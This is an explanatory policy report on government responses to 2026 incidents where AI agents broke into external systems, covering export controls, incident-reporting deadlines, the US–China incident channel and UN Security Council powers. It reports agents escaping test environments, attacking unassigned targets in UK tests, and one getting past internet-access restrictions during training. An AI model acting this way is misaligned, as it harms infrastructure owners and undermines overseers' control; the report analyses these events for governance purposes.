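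The order led to a worldwide shutdown of both models, although it covered only foreign nationals (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026)). Anthropic presumably could not check the nationality of every user. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the terms from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The government did not publish the risks that it and Anthropic had addressed, so it is hard to judge whether the models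 had become safer or the government had just obtained the promises it wanted.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of US export law directly against AI models rather than chips. The case shows that the government of a developer's home country can cut off users worldwide from a model within days. Several steps that looked doubtful in the scenarios happened quickly because one company alerted the government, one department made the decision, and the developer complied at once.

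The order also shows how easily such a power can miss the danger. On 18 June, six days into the suspension, OpenAI's agent entered the Australian government's health portal. The US order kept foreigners from using another company's released models, but OpenAI's agent ran on an unreleased model, and a restriction on customers does not cover a developer's own tests.

In a similar case, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, though Altman complained about "the government picking the customers". A version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still took part in the Hugging Face attack because it was one of the models OpenAI was testing. According to Avcioglu, the main driver of the attack was a research model that had no customers.

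After the break-ins became known, the United States responded with inquiries and a voluntary deal. In early September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A senator can demand documents and publicly embarrass a company, but he cannot order it to stop a test.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more legal power. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Reuters, 2026, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident (2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*), so it cannot have been a response to the break-ins, though the commission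 may since have extended it to cover them.

The White House preferred an agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. OpenAI had known about the Australian break-in for 29 days and told nobody. An external auditor might have helped, but only if it had been required to inform the affected government.

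On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). Such an appointment can settle who in Washington takes charge, which the scenario studies recommend deciding in advance. The appointment alone does not create a power to halt a model, so the force would have to use powers that other departments already hold, such as the export controls of June.

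### The European Union, Britain and China

On paper, the European Union has the most complete set of powers over these companies. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can send a developer a binding request for documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can call on the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

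The requests for information matter most here because the company has to answer the Commission. Delangue asked for OpenAI's records as a private citizen and had to wait for the company to decide what to publish. But a request does not stop anything while the company gathers its documents, and a recall can come only after a case that lawyers may dispute.

The break-ins also expose a limit of the Act, which does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission's lawyers could argue that a test becomes "real-world" once the agent has broken out of the test environment, though the drafters probably did not intend this. The EU's voluntary code of practice applies earlier, because companies that sign it promise to evaluate models at set points during development, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness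 in China* notes in its comparison with Chinese rules.

Britain mainly contributed technical evidence. On 28 September its AI Security Institute reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, with the cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of fully simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The institute had tested the model before release, but it published the findings more than three weeks after OpenAI began offering the model to customers. Such tests can warn governments what behaviour to expect, but they give Britain no power over the company. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive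 AI law and a single regulator.

China has more emergency planning than Britain, at least in its official documents. In September 2025 its main technical committee for cybersecurity standards issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including attacks generated by AI, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and tell providers what to do before, during and after an emergency. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add risk monitoring and security oversight of AI. Seventeen leading Chinese AI companies had already signed safety commitments in December 2024, and more joined in July 2025.

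The study of Chinese policy by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found that these measures mostly address harmful content and conventional security problems rather than prevent catastrophes. China's mandatory checks before release apply to services offered to the public. It is uncertain how well these checks would catch an agent that a company was still testing, and the same is true of the American export order and much of the EU's Act. In September 2026 China also agreed with the United States to set up a direct channel for AI incidents.

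### What 24 countries had in place

Australia's difficulties could have been bad luck, or a sign that most governments are unprepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, offers some evidence. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led this assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It used public information up to 31 August to examine six areas of readiness. Its 22 indicators covered laws and institutions as well as the technical ability to evaluate models, check compliance and respond to incidents. The assessment left out military AI.

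Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety and evaluation, checking whether companies comply, and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven of the 24) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The team also found marked gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

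The Australian case fits this pattern closely. Australia had a National Cyber Security Coordinator, an AI Safety Institute and a security operations centre staffed day and night, but it had no dependable way for a foreign company's security team to reach any of them.

The comparison has limits. Public documents show which arrangements a country has announced, but not whether anyone would read an incoming email. A government that keeps its crisis plans secret may also look less prepared than it is. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating the results as a ranking, and the data ends before the Australian disclosure and the reforms that followed. The report's contributors include Chinese technology companies, among them Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, so it is not fully independent. Still, its finding on incident reporting agrees with Australia's own experience.

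### Who ordered a halt

No government is known to have ordered an AI company to stop testing or training because of the break-ins. The companies themselves imposed most of the halts. The June suspension applied only to customers' access to two models, and it came before all the break-ins in this series that later became public, except Anthropic's earliest cases.

| Company | What it stopped | When |
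|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside parties and some higher-risk training | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Announced by 25 September |
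| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September |

OpenAI's August pauses, described in Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), came more than a month after the attack. Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's broader pause in September came after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked that pause to the probing of American government sites.

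Soon after the Australian break-in became public, OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*). Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

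These pauses achieved part of what a government order would have. They were probably also better targeted, because the companies knew which training runs and models were involved, while an official in Canberra or Washington would have had to ask the companies. OpenAI could stop the affected run on 20 September without waiting for a legal finding.

But the first round did not solve the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the next known escape from a restriction came 23 days later. The company may have made improvements in between, and the new incident may have had a different cause. Still, outsiders had no agreed test for judging whether the company was ready to restart. Mengesha's point about incentives also applies here, since competitors can catch up while one company pauses.

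There are reasons to hesitate before giving governments that job. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI company Tolmo, told reporters after the Hugging Face attack that technology available well outside the leading laboratories could carry out such breaches, Geo News reported. If he is right, halting OpenAI would have left other sources of attacks in place. A halt can also take tools away from defenders, as the June order did when it cut off models that some organisations were using to secure important software. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that a company under attack needs nearly the best models within hours or even minutes, and cannot wait for a vetting programme.

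Those objections are stronger against broad restrictions on who may use a model than against an order to stop a particular test whose agents are already inside somebody else's computers, because no defender needs that test to continue. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in July that neither laboratories nor government evaluators had the means to contain such an agent, monitor it and warn its victims before it does harm.

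The American government could probably have come closest to giving such an order, but in late September Trump was promising never to "stifle" AI. Other governments could question OpenAI, threaten it with future penalties or try to limit its access to their markets. OpenAI itself set the condition for ending the September pause, saying it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

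## How governments are alerted to an AI incident

OpenAI decided when to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in and which address to write to. A reporting deadline takes the decision about timing away from the developer, and the European Union, two American states and China have each set deadlines that could apply. But a deadline only gets the news to one government, and very little obliges that government to pass it on to others that need it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for such warnings.

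### From the company to a government

The EU's reporting deadlines are the most detailed. They come from the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI and depend on the harm a company's model contributed to.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
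| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A company has twice as long to report a death as a break-in. One reason may be that an intruder can still be moving through other networks while the company drafts its report, whereas it can take days to establish that a chatbot's advice contributed to a death. The deadline is counted from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, this principle should encourage companies to share information quickly.

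Companies that have not signed the code must still report serious incidents under the AI Act, but the Act only requires them to do so "without undue delay".

In the United States, individual states set the reporting deadlines. California already requires a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, New York will require one within 72 hours. Both states use the same narrow definition of an incident, under which the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack to California, because the agents copied data but injured nobody. The clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied, but only if the deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

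Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills to change this, including the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord, the companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator by any particular date. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and other AI incidents, but it can only recommend them.

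Even a prompt report to the US government would reach a small office. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one.

China's deadlines are the shortest, but they cover cyber incidents in general. Under measures in force since November 2025, a company or institution that runs a network has four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace authority, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The emergency guidelines for generative AI recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

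Lee and Hedlin think China's weakness is in how the government handles reports of an incident once it receives them. Responsibility for AI is split between the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies, and no central agency specialises in AI safety. Many of the most experienced technical experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's internal records. The government might therefore hear of an incident the same day but take a long time to find out what had happened.

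### One incident under each regime

Suppose the agent in the hospital example comes from a San Francisco developer that has signed the EU code. On Monday 1 March 2027, it locks the records of hospitals in Portugal, Kenya and Canada, as before, and also those of a hospital in Chengdu, China. The hospitals notice at once. The developer matches the attack to its logs on Friday 5 March, faster than OpenAI did in July.

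| Authority | Who must report | Deadline | Latest date it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial cyberspace authority in China | The Chengdu hospital | 4 hours | 1 March |
| Portugal's cyber incident authority | The Portuguese hospital, under EU cybersecurity rules | 24 hours for an early warning | 2 March |
| A public safety or law enforcement agency, under California's law | The developer, if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 6 March |
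| EU AI Office | The developer | 2 days if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise 5 | 7 or 10 March |
| New York State | The developer | 72 hours | 8 March |
| California's emergency services office | The developer | 15 days | 20 March |
| US federal government | Nobody under a specific AI law | None | No date |
| Kenyan and Canadian governments | Not the developer | None | No date |

Hospitals would report fastest, but officials in Chengdu and Lisbon would each open what looks like a ransomware case. Reports that mention an AI system would start arriving only on 6 March. As in the Medicare case, a stricter reporting deadline would not make them arrive sooner.

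The wait could be much longer if the agent ran on an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. Lee and Hedlin note that developers see far less of how people use or misuse a model once they have published its weights. The developer might then have no logs to match, and its reporting deadline might never start to run.

The EU deadline depends on whether technicians can restore the records. If they can, the disruption is not irreversible and the company has five days to report it. But the company may not know for weeks or months. A cautious company would assume the records cannot be restored and report within two days, while one that wanted more time could truthfully say that it did not know.

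The two American states may never receive reports either. If surgeons postpone operations and no patient is harmed, the event may not meet the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident, even though nobody can switch the agent off.

By the middle of the following week, the European Commission would probably know which company's agent was responsible, but Kenya's government would not. California's law allows officials to pass a report to the federal government but does not require them to, and no rule requires the US government or the Commission to notify Kenya. If the developer were Chinese, the Chinese government might have the facts within hours, but it would also have no obligation to warn other countries.

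### The US–China incident channel

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments are best placed to get a developer's account of an incident. Their agreement to warn each other came out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described a "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchange during the economic consultations in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the exchange, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

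The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) links the US-China talks on AI to a CNN story from two days earlier about a mistake by the US military. By its account, an intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

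Neither government has linked the ship to the channel, as the commentary acknowledges, and the commentary's case for a connection is based on the order of the dates. A hotline probably would not have helped, because the US military would have been unlikely to phone Beijing to ask about a ship that it suspected of smuggling nuclear parts.

The American and Chinese governments both announced the outcome at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its passage on AI. China's list of eight outcomes followed on 26 September, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

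| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

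The names differ because Trump says the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The difference could matter later, because an official in Washington might take "SI incident" to mean only a failure of the most powerful models, while an official in Beijing could report any accident involving AI. The American text's "by November" would also have allowed an earlier meeting, whereas the Chinese text fixed the month.

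Most importantly, the texts agree that the channel did not exist yet. They set no threshold for using it and no deadline for a warning, and they name no office on either side to answer. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) raises the same questions about thresholds and notifications, and notes that some people had compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone".

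The negotiators had apparently run out of time. A person involved on the Chinese side said the two countries had left the specific questions for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary called for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also called for consequences if a side failed to report, which goes well beyond a telephone line. Neither official text contains anything like that.

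Huxiu also identifies a dispute over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. If the American definition applied, China might have to report events on terms it had not agreed to, so it insists on equal treatment.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start cooperating first, since the federal government might move slowly. California collects incident reports, which the federal government does not do systematically. But a state cannot speak for the federal government or the armed forces, which the Chinese government would most want to hear from if it suspected an attack.

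In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The fact sheet had said roughly the same six weeks earlier. He said the United States also expected the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and lead the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

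Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, shipping and farm exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump told the summit that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja reported that details of the channel were still to be settled in the following days.

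The leaders' meeting does not seem to have been the exchange they had promised in September, although The Korea Times had expected it might be. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate round for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade negotiations. On 24 November Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, with a note that the next dialogue was due that month. It is unclear whether the 27 November round went ahead, and there is no public sign that either government has used the channel or named the people who would answer it.

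### Older hotlines

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable route, the equipment and each side's duty to keep the link working. The hotline opened 71 days later. It carried typed text because leaders could study a written message before answering. Both sides used it during the Middle East war of June 1967 to explain their intentions.

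Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen 55 days after the US–China channel was promised, so it was not yet slow by the standard of the US–Soviet hotline. But the 1963 hotline memorandum had settled the practical questions before anyone signed it. The Americans and Soviets did not agree until 1971 on a list of events that they had to report at once, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They had used the hotline during a war by then, so a channel can be useful before anyone has defined an incident.

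A government may first learn of an AI incident from outside its own ranks, whereas a government that loses control of a missile hears about it from its own officers. If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power station, for example, the company and the Chinese authorities may both know before the American president does.

The United States and China have their own military lines of communication. In 1998 their defence ministers agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea, the first confidence-building arrangement between the two armed forces, according to World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤 磋商海空相遇準則* (2026). Officers meet to review how ships and aircraft behave in close encounters, and did so in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while the two countries' leaders were in Shenzhen. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November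 to discuss extra channels, and the Chinese list of September outcomes includes a planned memorandum on the subject.

These arrangements have tended to fail when relations were at their worst. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. China cancelled the maritime consultations in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart about the Chinese balloon that the US had just shot down.

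The AI channel may be just as vulnerable because it is part of a set of trade talks, and a tariff dispute could interrupt it even if no AI incident had gone badly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported after Shenzhen that new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal already threatened the improvement in relations.

### What the channel could carry

Critics of the channel doubt that the governments would have useful information to send through it. Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese AI companies do not supply the information the channel would need, and that both countries have to fix this at home first. They want the United States to adopt binding rules on testing and independent audits, and China to connect the agencies with authority more closely to the people with expertise. Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect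 from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash.

Some cases would be awkward under any definition. For example, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign that met Gomez and colleagues' test for escalation. But the US government would gain little by warning China about it, and a warning might reveal how investigators had found the group.

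The channel is mainly meant to keep one government from mistaking an AI incident for an attack by the other. An essay from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, calls in its title for "a habit of talking" before the first crisis (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*). Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either the American or the Chinese government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

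In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, argues that regular contact between officials and between the armed forces could make the US-China relationship less dependent on how well Trump and Xi get on. The September talks provide a little evidence for this. Huxiu notes that China took part even though, less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. The two sides also kept chip export controls off the agenda.

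Much of this disagreement can be resolved by considering what each message has to achieve. An American president can find out from his own agencies, without any company's logs, whether they were behind an attack on a Chinese power station, and could tell Xi within the hour. Xi might not believe him, though years of routine contact could help. But to stop the agent, Chinese engineers would need information from the company about which computers the agent was running on and which passwords it held.

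So the channel could help prevent a military reaction even in its present, undefined state, if somebody answers. It could do much less to contain an agent. In July, OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government could not have named the culprit during that week. But if the Chinese government had asked about the attack on the first day, the US government might have asked American developers to check their logs, and the search could have started sooner. The channel may therefore be most useful when the country with the victims contacts the country with the developers, which gets less attention than the reverse.

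### Lines for the other governments

For countries outside the US–China channel, such as Portugal, Kenya and Canada, the closest thing to a worldwide hotline is a UN directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomat and a technical expert whom other states may contact, and more than 100 states have joined. The UN runs the directory and regularly checks that the contacts respond. States message each other directly, and a state that receives a message has no legal duty to reply.

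An agent that breaks into a hospital causes a cyber incident, so Kenya could use the directory to ask for American help without waiting for a new agreement on AI. The directory would be less suitable for the Chilean pharmacy agent that doubled doses, because nobody broke into anything. No state is publicly known to have used it for an AI incident, though such messages are normally confidential. The directory could not have helped in the Medicare case, because OpenAI is not a state and no government is known to have learned of the break-in before Australia did.

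The OECD has worked on what incident reports should contain. In February 2025 it published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. If regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Nairobi all used it, they could more easily notice that they were dealing with the same agent. But the framework is voluntary, sets no deadline for reporting and designates no office to receive reports. The OECD also compiles a public monitor of AI incidents from news coverage. The monitor is useful for studying trends, but it could not have picked up the Medicare break-in until Albanese had announced it.

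The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a 2023 code of conduct that encourages AI developers to share information about incidents with each other and with governments. Since 2025, companies have also been able to answer a standard OECD-published questionnaire on how they manage AI risks, and about twenty did so in the first round. The answers describe companies' general procedures for handling incidents rather than particular incidents, so they would not alert a government to an AI agent inside its hospitals' computer systems.

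If Kenya's contact point reached Washington on 1 March, the American official would first have to ask developers whether the agent was theirs. No federal law specific to AI would have required them to tell anyone, and in the example the agent's developer would not know it was theirs until Friday.

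## How the UN can call an emergency session

On 1 March, the day the hospitals lost their records, Kenya could request a Security Council meeting without waiting for Washington's answer. The Council's president would have to call the meeting, and no single country could prevent it. Any of the five permanent members could still veto a binding decision.

### Calling the Security Council

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 28 of the United Nations Charter, all 15 must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so the Council can function continuously.

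The United Nations' *Chapter I* requires the Security Council's president to call a meeting when any Council member asks. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* recounts that France and the United Kingdom initiated a meeting on eastern Aleppo in November 2016, although Russia attacked their motives. Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, any UN member, even one without a Council seat, can bring up a situation that might lead to international friction. The General Assembly and the Secretary-General can also refer matters to the Council.

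The rules do not say how soon the president must hold the meeting. The agenda normally goes out three days before the meeting, but in urgent cases it can accompany the notice of the meeting. The Council met on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on the United States, and condemned them. Members sometimes argue about the timing, and a United Nations survey of the Council's practice in the early 2000s records one urgent request that drew several complaints.

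The veto does not apply to holding a Security Council meeting because that is a procedural decision. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs the votes of any nine members. Other decisions also need the agreement of the permanent members, although by long practice a permanent member's abstention does not block them. When the great powers explained the voting system in 1945, they accepted that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute.

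An opponent can still force a procedural vote on whether to hold the meeting. Russia did so in January 2022, when the United States wanted to discuss the Russian troops on Ukraine's border. Ten members voted for the meeting, and it took place. In March 2018, a proposed meeting on human rights in Syria did not take place because only eight members supported it.

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General, on his own initiative, bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. António Guterres invoked it over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, for the first time since taking office in 2017. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed the resolution calling for a ceasefire. In September 2026, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's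 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He is not publicly known to have invoked Article 99 over it.

### What the Council can order

Before the Security Council can impose enforcement measures, it must determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (United Nations, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*). The Charter defines none of these terms. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that they were left undefined to give the Council flexibility in unforeseen crises, but that this has caused strain because the five countries with a veto control what counts as a threat.

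Once the Council has made the finding, Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives it wide powers. Under Article 40 it can call for provisional measures that do not prejudge anyone's claims. In an AI emergency, it might ask a government to keep a system offline while investigators look for the cause. Article 41 covers measures short of force, and its 1945 list includes interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". That wording could plausibly cover disconnecting a data centre. Article 42 allows military action if such measures are inadequate.

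All UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 48 the Council can choose to require action from only some of them, such as the countries where an agent is running. The Charter protects members' domestic affairs, but not from enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government also could not refuse by citing a trade agreement that protected the cloud company, because Charter obligations come first under Article 103.

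The Security Council has dealt with private actors before by telling governments to regulate them. Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the September 2001 attacks, required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In 2004, resolution 1540 required states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every government to make AI developers report an escaped agent, if the Council's members agreed that the danger was serious enough.

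### Ebola and COVID-19

The best evidence on whether they would agree comes from two epidemics, because a virus also crosses borders without anyone having attacked.

On 18 September 2014 the Security Council adopted resolution 2177, in which it found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The Council had never before made such a finding about a disease. Liberia and Sierra Leone, two of the three worst-hit countries, had recently come out of civil wars, and the Council warned that the outbreak could cause unrest and undo their rebuilding. It called on governments to send help and lift travel restrictions but did not invoke Chapter VII, so the finding did not lead to sanctions or other enforcement measures.

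The Council responded more slowly to COVID-19, even though the disease affected every country. The WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The Council first met to discuss it 29 days later and adopted resolution 2532 only on 1 July, 112 days after the WHO's statement. Much of the delay came from a dispute between the United States and China over whether the text should mention the WHO. The resolution demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, wording from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes peacefully. This was weaker than the Council's finding on Ebola.

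The Security Council can treat a danger that nobody intended as a threat to the peace, and whether it does so doesn't depend on the number of victims. Ebola killed about 11,000 people, far fewer than COVID-19, but no permanent member had a reason to contest the finding that it was such a threat. An AI emergency would probably be more like COVID-19, since the American and Chinese governments would both care about who was blamed.

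In both epidemics, the WHO had already declared an international emergency. There is no equivalent body for AI, so the Council's members might have to argue about the facts as well as the law.

### Could an AI emergency be a threat to the peace?

The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants the Security Council to clarify how Article 39 applies to AI. It recommends that the Council hold regular briefings, include AI in its work on particular countries, and use its existing expert groups to monitor violations that involve AI. It does not recommend a new committee or agenda item, because the permanent members would not agree to one. The center thinks the Council already has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them.

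The first argument for reading Article 39 broadly is that the Security Council has long applied it to more than attacks by one state on another. Before the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, a European diplomat told Reuters that the risk of AI losing control fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The diplomat and France both linked AI to dangers the Council already deals with. The diplomat worried mainly that algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war, while France said AI spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

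The Security Council could identify a threat to peace more easily in some AI emergencies than in others. If an escaped AI agent shut down a power station and the victim's government suspected a rival, the threat would be possible retaliation, which the Council could recognise without a new theory of AI. The threat is less clear when hospitals fail. Cancelled operations in Lisbon or Toronto would be unlikely to cause the kind of instability that the Council feared from Ebola in Liberia. A long hospital failure in a country already close to conflict would be more like the Ebola case.

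Two permanent members have resisted a larger role for the Council. According to the Stimson Center, the United States rejected centralised international control of AI in a September 2025 debate, and Russia said that work in the Council would duplicate work elsewhere. A year later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that it should share good practice instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

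These are objections to permanent rules, and a government could hold them and still vote to stop one dangerous agent. But even a finding on a single incident would set a precedent, which may make a permanent member hesitate. It would help if the Council discussed beforehand which facts would indicate a threat. The immediate triggers proposed by Gomez and colleagues, such as a developer that cannot show it can stop its system, would be a reasonable start. They would not bind the Council, but they would leave its members less to argue about in an emergency.

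### The General Assembly's route

The General Assembly can take up a matter that a veto has blocked in the Security Council. The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), adopted during the Korean War, created a fast procedure for this. The resolution applies if disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from doing its job and there "appears to be" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly can judge this for itself, without a Council finding under Article 39.

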